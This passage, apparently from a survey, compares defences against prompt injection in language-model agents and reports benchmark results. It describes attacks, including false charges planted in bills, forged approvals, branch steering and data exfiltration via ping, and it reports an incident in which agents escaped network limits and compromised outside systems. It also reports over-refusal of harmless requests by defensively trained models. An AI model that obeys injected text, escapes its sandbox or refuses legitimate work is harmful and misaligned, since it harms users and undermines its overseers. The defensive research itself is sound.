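Kariyappa and Suh suspected that marking the levels only at the input lets the signal fade in later layers, so they added it at every layer. This adds only about 400,000 parameters to a model with 8 billion. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the success rate of attacks optimised with access to the model's parameters by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2. In one of their two sets of tests, though, the injected instruction was just to print a fixed phrase, and resisting that is very different from noticing a false service charge on a bill.

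In principle, a ranking allows an agent to use what it reads. If a user asks an agent to do what Alice asked in her email, Alice's instructions don't conflict with the user's, so the agent should follow them. But a model might learn something simpler from the training, such as to avoid acting on outside text. The ranking also doesn't protect against a misleading system prompt, because that prompt ranks highest and the training makes the model more likely to obey it.

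Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a sign that SecAlign's training has side effects. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and its SecAlign version 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public competition, and asked for a summary with a security alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email as the attackers wanted, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. The SecAlign version was also worse at judging permission in the paired-email test, where it was more likely to send unauthorised replies.

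### Harmless questions that trained models refuse

Li and colleagues tested whether defensive training teaches models to recognise harmful intent or only superficial signs of an attack. They put two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt and counted how often the models refused each one. Besides SecAlign, they tested StruQ, which trains a model on correct responses to prompts with separate fields for instructions and data. The table shows refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

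| Model | Defensive training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the training data, an extra task late in the prompt is usually an attack, so a model can score well by refusing whatever comes second. Refusing second tasks would offer little protection against context-aware injection, because a false service charge in the middle of a bill doesn't look like a second task. It could also lead the model to refuse a legitimate request when a user asks for two things.

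Words associated with attacks affected the trained models much less than they affected the detectors. On the 113 prompts containing such words, SecAlign raised Llama 3's rejection rate from 7.1% to 15.9% but lowered Mistral's from 2.7% to zero. All these results come from older, fairly small models answering single prompts, and Li and colleagues did not test agents that use tools.

### Training that preserves the use of tool results

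RAISED, which Dhouib and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to avoid these side effects. They argue that earlier training constantly teaches a model not to follow injected instructions in tool results but gives it little practice in following legitimate ones. This would explain why trained models stopped when a website asked for a verification code, even though the user's task required it.

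The method uses two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen and generates small tasks, each with working tools and a program that checks success. Many of the tasks require the agent to follow guidance in a tool result. The frozen copy solves the tasks, and the researchers keep the successful runs. In a separate step, the frozen copy writes injections to insert into the tool results.

The researchers then train the second copy to behave as the frozen copy did without the injection. At each token i, let qᵢ be the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token in the clean run. Let pᵢ be the second copy's probabilities at the same point, with or without an injection in the earlier text. The training minimises the sum over all tokens of

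D(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ) = Σᵥ qᵢ(v) · ln(qᵢ(v) / pᵢ(v)),

where v ranges over the possible next tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose that after reading a clean bill, the frozen copy has a 90% probability of reporting that the bill is paid and a 10% probability of checking the balance. If an injection changes the second copy's probabilities to 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training reduces this divergence by moving the second copy back towards 90% and 10%. The legitimate parts of the bill stay in the text, so training does not push the model to ignore them.

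The table compares RAISED with SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, on Gemma 4 12B. In AgentDyn, the outside content can include legitimate instructions that the agent must follow.

| Training | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: clean utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
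| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the attacks, but SecAlign++ reduced utility on AgentDyn by 16 percentage points, while RAISED reduced it by less than two. RAISED also cut attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model that was already fairly resistant. These results are good evidence that a model can resist injection without distrusting all tool results.

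The RAISED results are weaker evidence about context-aware injection, because the frozen copy wrote the training injections without access to the user's request and the tests used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the defence. RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes, as Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge. If a misleading system prompt would lead the original model to pay a stranger, it would probably lead the trained model to do the same.

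### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL limits what an observation can change, whether or not the model recognises an attack. Dhouib and colleagues describe it as fixing the order of operations from the user's request and enforcing, outside the model, rules about how data is used. For the electricity bill, a planning model might write three steps before any part of the system opened the bill: find the latest bill, read the amount and account number, and make one payment. The bill could then supply the amount and account number, but a note about a service charge could not add a second payment.

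Fixing the agent's steps in advance is a stronger protection than a detector or a trained habit because it doesn't depend on how the injection is worded. But it doesn't ensure that the data used in those steps is correct. If an attacker has changed the account number on a bill, the agent will send the one planned payment to the wrong account unless a rule about the data prevents it. A rule against paying any account number found in a bill would stop the attack, but it would also stop legitimate payments.

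A request to do what Alice asked in her email is harder still, because the planner can't write the steps without knowing what she asked. Weng and colleagues point out that treating her email only as data leaves the agent with nothing to do. But if the planner reads the email, anyone who can alter the email can alter the plan. The agent could instead show the email to the user and ask for new instructions. This is safer, but the user then does part of the work.

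Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a similar objection using the example of a travel refund. A defence that prevents an email from influencing the agent's actions would also block a refund that the head of department had approved. A plan could include a branch for approved refunds, but a forged approval would trigger it too.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo. On 40 tasks without an attack, the defended agent completed 30.0%, compared with 80.0% for the undefended agent, and processed almost five times as much text. In the attacked runs, it never achieved the attacker's goal and never called a tool that could change anything, such as one that makes a payment or sends a message. Some of the users' tasks require such calls, so the agent was secure partly because it did not act. This was a single test on a 2025 model, and a model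 that writes better plans might complete more tasks.

CaMeL protects the plan from observations but not from the planner's trusted instructions. If those include a system prompt with a false rule, the rule can become part of the plan.

### Checking the evidence for an action

ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues designed to defend against context-aware injection, lets observations influence the agent but checks the evidence for each action that would change something. In the earlier example of the $90 electricity bill, it would check the evidence for the second $90 payment, which the planted note asks the agent to send to a different account as a service charge.

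1. ARGUS starts a graph that records which text influenced which action. It enters the system prompt and the user's request and labels both benign. It also derives three limits from the request, one of which might be that the task is to pay an electricity bill.
2. The agent opens the bill. Reading changes nothing, so ARGUS allows it and adds the bill to the graph, linked to the action that fetched it.
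3. A language model divides the bill into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. The amount due and the company's account number are benign. The note is anomalous because nothing the agent has read supports a service charge.
4. The agent proposes to pay the company $90. ARGUS traces the amount and the account number to benign passages, checks the payment against the three limits and releases it.
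5. The agent proposes to send $90 to the other account. That account number appears only in the anomalous note, and the benign passages alone don't support it. ARGUS blocks the payment and sends the agent a hint to verify the payee.

The second payment might pass the three limits, since a service charge sounds like part of a bill, but the check on evidence stops it. ARGUS leaves anomalous passages in the agent's context, because deleting them all reduced utility in early tests and many do no harm unless the agent acts on them. Keeping them also lets the agent act on outside instructions when the user's request leads to them. In one test, a landlord's notice supplied the details of an update the user had asked for, and ARGUS allowed the update.

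Weng and colleagues built the AgentLure benchmark to test ARGUS. It combines 40 context-dependent tasks with eight types of context-aware attack to make 320 samples. The tasks cover banking, travel, office work and Slack, and the agent and ARGUS both ran on GPT-4o-mini. ARGUS reduced attack success from 28.8% (92 samples) to 3.8% (12 samples). Utility without an attack fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 40.

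Utility under attack was much lower. The agent completed the user's task in 38.4% of attacked samples without ARGUS and 34.1% with it. In at least 62% of the samples with ARGUS, the attack failed but the agent still didn't complete the user's task. Weng and colleagues' overall score doesn't include these failures because it combines attack success with clean utility. The defence makes a diverted payment much less likely, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent's work can still do so.

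The four people who built the benchmark also rewrote the attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS, including records of how it had blocked the originals. Attack success rose to 5.9%, mostly because attacks using messages that hand work from one agent to another succeeded in 15.0% of samples, up from 2.5%. Such messages normally contain claims about what an earlier agent was told to do, so a false claim stands out less. The researchers tested each rewritten attack only once, and an attacker with more attempts might do better.

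The checks are only as reliable as the language model that performs them. When the researchers removed the step that labels passages, attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time, nearly as often as with no defence. ARGUS also treats the system prompt as trusted from the start. If an attacker or a careless developer had listed the stranger's company there as an approved supplier, the note about the service charge would appear to be supported. The limits derived from the user's request might still block the payment, but the check on evidence probably wouldn't.

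### An auditor that does not read the source material

AgentVisor, from Ying and colleagues, also checks each tool call but keeps outside text away from the auditor, a second language model, so that an injection can't mislead it directly. The auditor reads the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier steps. It checks whether the system prompt allows the tool, whether the call serves the user's request and whether details such as the recipient are consistent with what came before.

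If a check fails, the auditor explains why and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. In a test of indirect injections, utility under attack was 66.7% with this explanation and chance to revise, and 13.3% when the auditor only blocked calls. But the software runs the revised call without a second audit, so an agent that repeats its mistake can still do harm.

With GPT-4o as the agent, AgentVisor reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's "important message" attack from 45.1% to 0.7%, with clean utility at 85.0%. Ying and colleagues tested only fixed-template attacks, not context-aware ones, which could be much harder for this design to stop. For example, the auditor can't check a payment to the electricity company unless its record includes the account number from the bill, but including that number could also let in a false one.

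AgentVisor relies more explicitly on the system prompt than ARGUS does, because its first check uses that prompt as the standard for what the agent may do.

### Comparisons on context-dependent tasks

Wang and colleagues' AgentPI benchmark compares eight defences on the five types of context-dependent task in their survey. Four change the text, for example by repeating the user's request, and four check or restrict tool calls. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

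The best defences almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to a different tool or abused its permission to follow a document. They did much less against false details, false conditions and corrupted calculations, because the resulting tool calls look legitimate. The size of the improvement is unclear, since the text calls it insignificant while a summary gives attack success rates below 50% with defences and above 70% without.

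No defence combined security that people can explain with utility and speed. Progent, which enforces rules about tool use, was among the most secure but completed less than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. It was faster than the undefended agent only because it often ended runs early. Task Shield, which uses a language model to check whether each call serves the user's request, took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Methods that changed the text were fast and preserved utility but gave little protection.

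AgentLure allows a later comparison, also with GPT-4o-mini. "Text processed" is relative to the undefended agent.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | Marks where outside text begins and ends | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% | 0.96 |
| Warning | Tells the agent not to follow outside instructions | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 0.95 |
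| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% | 14.11 |
| InjecGuard | Detects injected text | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 1.56 |
| ACE | Limits tool calls to a plan made from the request | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 1.26 |
| ToolFilter | Allows only tools that the request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81 |
| DRIFT | Checks departures from an expected plan | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88 |
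| ARGUS | Checks the evidence for each action | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24 |
| MELON | Repeats the run with the user's request hidden and compares tool calls | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27 |

Attacks succeeded slightly more often with delimiters or a warning than with no defence, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Protective wording worked well in the *INFUSE* tests and in Reflection AI's comparison, but it seems to help less when the agent has to rely on outside text.

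MELON had the lowest attack success rate but completed the user's task in only 10.9% of attacked samples. On AgentPI, however, it gave little protection against false details and conditions, so a defence's results can depend heavily on the benchmark.

ARGUS comes closer than any of the eight AgentPI defences to combining security with utility, which suggests that the AgentPI result is not a permanent limit. But the team that designed ARGUS also built AgentLure, and it reported how much text ARGUS processed, not how long it took, so its speed is unclear. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models might make fewer mistakes both as agents and as auditors.

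### Combining defences

Since each defence misses some attacks, developers often use several together. Chen and colleagues tested 65 single defences and combinations on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The undefended agent completed 80.0% of clean tasks, and attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. With delimiters and ToolFilter together, it completed 77.5% of tasks, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, and the agent processed 40% less text.

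Another combination had one defence that marked outside text, two that cleaned it and one that checked tool calls. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only two of 40 clean tasks (5.0%). The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences.

In one case from a later test, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The first defence added markers to the title, which made it long enough for the second defence to examine. The second defence treated "Help" as a command and deleted it, so the agent wrote only "me". When the researchers reversed the order of the two defences, the agent copied the title correctly.

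The extra defences did not help against better attacks either. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each complete combination, 8.0% succeeded against the pair and 8.0% against the set of four. Keeping a record of where cleaned text had come from recovered some of the lost utility. It raised the four-defence agent's completion rate from 5.0% to 35.0%, and none of the original attacks succeeded.

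The researchers turned such repairs into 11 rules, including preserving the user's original request and never altering file identifiers. They had a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra apply the rules to six new pairs of defences. The average completion rate on clean tasks rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when the coding agent had only the source code. Under attack, the average completion rate rose from 60.1% to 87.2%. Each pair faced only eight different tasks, so 100% overstates how reliable the repaired pairs would be in general use.

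The good result for delimiters and ToolFilter may also not hold for context-dependent tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, the user's request in AgentDojo usually specifies the action, so a filter can often predict which tools the agent will need. On AgentLure, ToolFilter alone reduced clean utility from 92.5% to 65.0%.

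## Whether such attacks can be ruled out in principle

The defences compared so far let some attacks through, reduced the agent's utility, or did both. Better engineering might remove these problems, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some will always remain, because agents sometimes have to act on claims they can't check.

### The argument

In their travel refund example, suppose the user has asked the agent to process approved refunds, and an email states that the head of department has approved one. The argument has four steps:

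1. When the agent has to decide, it can't verify the approval.
2. An attacker can send the same email without any approval, so the genuine and forged cases look identical to the agent.
3. The agent's decision can depend only on what it has observed, so it is equally likely to pay in both cases.
4. Any change that makes the agent less likely to pay the forged refund makes it equally less likely to pay the genuine one.

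The third step holds no matter how capable the model is. A more capable model might notice a clumsy forgery or think of a record to check, but then the two cases would no longer look identical to it.

The argument also covers emails that appeal to the user's interests rather than claim approval. For example, an email might say that an important client is about to leave, and the agent may have no way to check whether this is true.

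### The formal version

Let w be a state of the world. After doing whatever checks are available to it, the agent observes

O(w) = (z(w), u(w)),

where z is the verified evidence and u is everything else it knows, including unverified claims. For an action a, ok(w, a) is 1 if the action is appropriate in w and 0 if it isn't. A policy π gives the probability π(o, a) that the agent takes action a after observing o.

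Suppose there are two states, w⁺ and w⁻, such that

ok(w⁺, a) = 1, ok(w⁻, a) = 0 and O(w⁺) = O(w⁻),

and an attacker can produce the unverified part of w⁻ by changing only inputs the attacker controls. Because the observations are the same, the agent acts with the same probability p in both states. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the appropriate action with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 1/2 or more. An agent that never chooses at random is certain to make one of them.

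The algebra is simple, and the main question is whether such pairs of states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that they do in every deployment. A trusted verifier that correctly told the agent whether the action was appropriate would remove the pair. They extend the result to every set of checks the agent might use, but only by assuming that each set leaves at least one such pair.

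The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked action appears legitimate. The informal argument is that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. But inventing more contexts doesn't help an attacker if the decision depends on one fact that the agent can check. For example, if the agent pays only refunds listed in a finance system that outsiders can't edit, an email can't get an unlisted refund paid. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often identical pairs occur, so it would hold even if an agent met only one such pair in a million tasks.

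*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a different impossibility result for programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Suppose the possible prompts form a connected space and the program is continuous, meaning that small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. If the program leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly at the limit of what counts as safe. Under further conditions, some prompts remain over the limit after rewriting. This result doesn't cover a permission check outside the model, but the argument about identical observations does, because ordinary software can't distinguish two cases from the same evidence either.

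### An illustration with costs

The theorem treats both errors alike, but paying a thief is usually worse than delaying a refund. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent receives many requests that look identical, and a fraction q of them are forged. Acting on a genuine request brings a benefit B, acting on a forged one causes a harm H, and refusing brings neither. The average result of acting is (1 − q)B − qH, so the agent should act only if

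q/(1 − q) < B/H.

If one request in 200 is forged, the left side is 1/199. When H is 100 times B, the right side is 1/100, which is larger, so the agent should act. When H is 1,000 times B, the right side is 1/1,000, which is smaller, so the agent should refuse. So the same evidence can justify confirming a meeting but not transferring money.

Acting on only a random share of requests doesn't avoid the trade-off. If 50 out of 10,000 requests were forged, an agent that acted on a random 90% would, on average, carry out 45 attacks and block 995 genuine requests.

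The calculation treats q as fixed. But if an agent is known to act on a certain kind of request, more people will forge requests of that kind, and q may rise until acting is no longer worthwhile.

### Signatures, user approval and narrower permissions

A digital signature moves a claim from the unverified part of the observation to the verified part. If the head of department signs approvals with a key that the attacker doesn't have, the forged email no longer looks like the genuine one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, suggests that signed documents could justify looser restrictions on an agent. But it warns that a signature doesn't make a document safe or correct. An attacker who tricks the head of department into signing the approval would still get the refund.

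Asking the user gives the agent evidence from the person whose wishes matter. In the illustration, suppose the inconvenience of asking is c and the user always answers correctly. The average benefit of asking is then (1 − q)B − c, which is better than acting without asking whenever c < qH. With one forgery in 200 and H at 100 times B, asking is better if c is less than half of B. When H is 1,000 times B, the agent would otherwise refuse, and asking is better than refusing if c is less than 0.995B.

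Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that users typically can't judge whether a request described as "connectivity verification" is legitimate. Asking the user helps when they know something the agent doesn't, such as whether they ordered the goods on an invoice. Otherwise, the user has no better way than the agent to distinguish a legitimate request from an identical malicious one.

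What an injection can do also depends on what the user has approved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two agents that need the user's approval before they send a message. If the approval covers any use of the email tool, an injection can make the agent send private data before it sends the approved reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injection can't make the agent send anything else, although an attacker who can observe the timing may still learn whether the private data matches the reply.

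Narrower permissions block a whole class of actions in advance, but they don't help an agent tell genuine requests from forged ones. The user loses nothing if they never need the blocked actions. For example, an assistant that only summarises email doesn't need a tool for sending it. Formally, for this assistant there is no state w⁺ in which sending would be appropriate.

Permissions can also have gaps. In the *Silent Egress* experiments, a list of allowed web domains blocked every leak to clearly external addresses, but an attacker could still send data through a compromised site on the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many network commands but not before running "ping". An injection could hide stolen data in the address that ping looked up.

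### The case for architecture

Supporters of architectural defences argue that security shouldn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to an untrusted program in an operating system. A separate component, the reference monitor, checks every action against an explicit policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids, even if an injection has completely taken over the model. People can read the policy, test it against a specification and tighten it without allowing anything it already blocked. The paper examines 11 real attacks and argues that established security principles could have prevented them. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also favours system-enforced boundaries over instructions in a prompt.

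Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designing agents so that untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. One way to do this is to fix the agent's plan before it reads such input, as CaMeL does, although an injection can still alter details such as the text of a planned email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES keeps untrusted data out of the main model's context and can block an important action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. On AgentDojo, the researchers found no attacks that genuinely succeeded once FIDES enforced these policies.

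When a decision depends on untrusted text, a second model without tools can reduce the text to a yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. This defends well against planted commands, but a forged approval could still get through because it needs only one false "yes".

Dongol gives computer-checked proofs about agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text, and counts the agent as secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. One theorem shows that, under stated conditions, an agent is secure if, before first reading untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. An agent that has to reply to an email after reading it couldn't work this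 way.

Dongol's definition also allows some actions that the user didn't authorise. In one example, a user lets an agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection makes the agent send it in response to an email that isn't a meeting request. The definition counts this as secure because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. The proofs also don't cover attacks that cause harm without leaking data, or agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes.

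A guarantee also requires the monitor to cover every route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident that occurred during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI. The company's agents escaped network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No outside attacker was involved. The paper treats the incident as a failure to apply the principles fully, but acknowledges that they are difficult to apply to large, general-purpose services.

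### How much outside material an agent must act on

None of these designs contradicts the theorem. Their supporters in effect set p to zero for important actions that would rest on unverified claims, and accept that the agent will block some legitimate actions. They disagree with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian about how much useful work this prevents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents become more autonomous, but don't measure how common such cases are.

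Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant should very rarely need to use untrusted data to decide which actions to take or in what order. In one of their examples, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The steps can be fixed in advance, but the sender still influences what the assistant looks up and discloses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose agents still cannot be secured, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

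Costa and colleagues classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo by whether a single sequence of tool calls would work whatever the data contained. For 20 of them, no single sequence would. These made up 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES completed 52.5% with its policies enforced. Many of FIDES's failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Others were mistakes by GPT-4o, so a better model would narrow the gap.

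Even the other 77 tasks may depend on unverified facts, such as the account number on a bill. In their AutoDojo benchmark, Ma and colleagues divide tasks into three groups by how much the user leaves to outside content. The user may specify everything, leave out details such as the payee, or let the content determine which actions to take, as with a request to do everything on an online to-do list. They found that how well defences worked was closely related to how much the user left open.

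Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem especially hard to isolate, because they normally look at the screen before each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. A planner that never sees the screen writes a program with branches for foreseeable situations, such as a cookie notice. A second model looks at the screen and supplies the information the program needs.

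The researchers conclude that such tasks often depend less on data than they appear to. The main figure they report is that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the isolated version completed 62 at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. This is a strong result for a planner that can't see the screen, but a user would notice the lower success rate.

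The design also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which false information sends the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. In one test, the agent clicked an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that limits the websites and tools available on each branch. If the planner determines that only an untrusted observation can establish a condition, COBRA asks the user before finalizing the plan. This avoids relying on an unverified claim but makes the agent less autonomous.

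Other researchers think fixed plans exclude a lot of useful work. Each of the 60 user tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) requires the agent to adjust its plan and includes helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their utility on these tasks. *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that users can't realistically declare all the allowed policies in advance for long tasks in a computer terminal, because the necessary steps emerge only as the agent explores.

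These benchmarks can't settle the disagreement, because their designers chose the tasks. About a fifth of the tasks in AgentDojo are data-dependent, as are all of those in AgentDyn, but neither figure is an estimate of how common such tasks are in real use. A representative sample of real requests would be more informative, especially if it included a record of which outside claims the agent could have checked.

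### If the system prompt is unreliable

The theorem can also apply to a false system prompt. Suppose the prompt states that messages from suppliers are always genuine. The developer may have good reason to believe this, or an attacker may have inserted the line. If the agent can't tell which, it should treat the statement as unverified. But an agent can't easily treat its system prompt that way, because it uses the prompt to judge everything else.

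A misleading prompt can also cause errors that don't follow from the theorem. If the company's records show that an invoice's account number is false, the agent could avoid the error by checking them, but it may skip this check if its prompt describes every supplier as trustworthy.

Like CaMeL, the other architectural defences don't protect against a false rule in what they trust. Costa and colleagues assume that system messages are trustworthy, and Dongol assumes a trusted plan and monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating written instructions, including system prompts, into formal policies. It regards a translation as correct if the policy and the text always permit the same actions, so a correct translation of a mistaken prompt would preserve the mistake.

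A limit from an independent source could reduce the damage. For example, a bank might refuse large payments to new payees whatever the agent's system prompt contains. This works only if the limit doesn't repeat the same mistake. If the developer who trusted every supplier had also exempted suppliers from the bank's limit, the payment would still go through.
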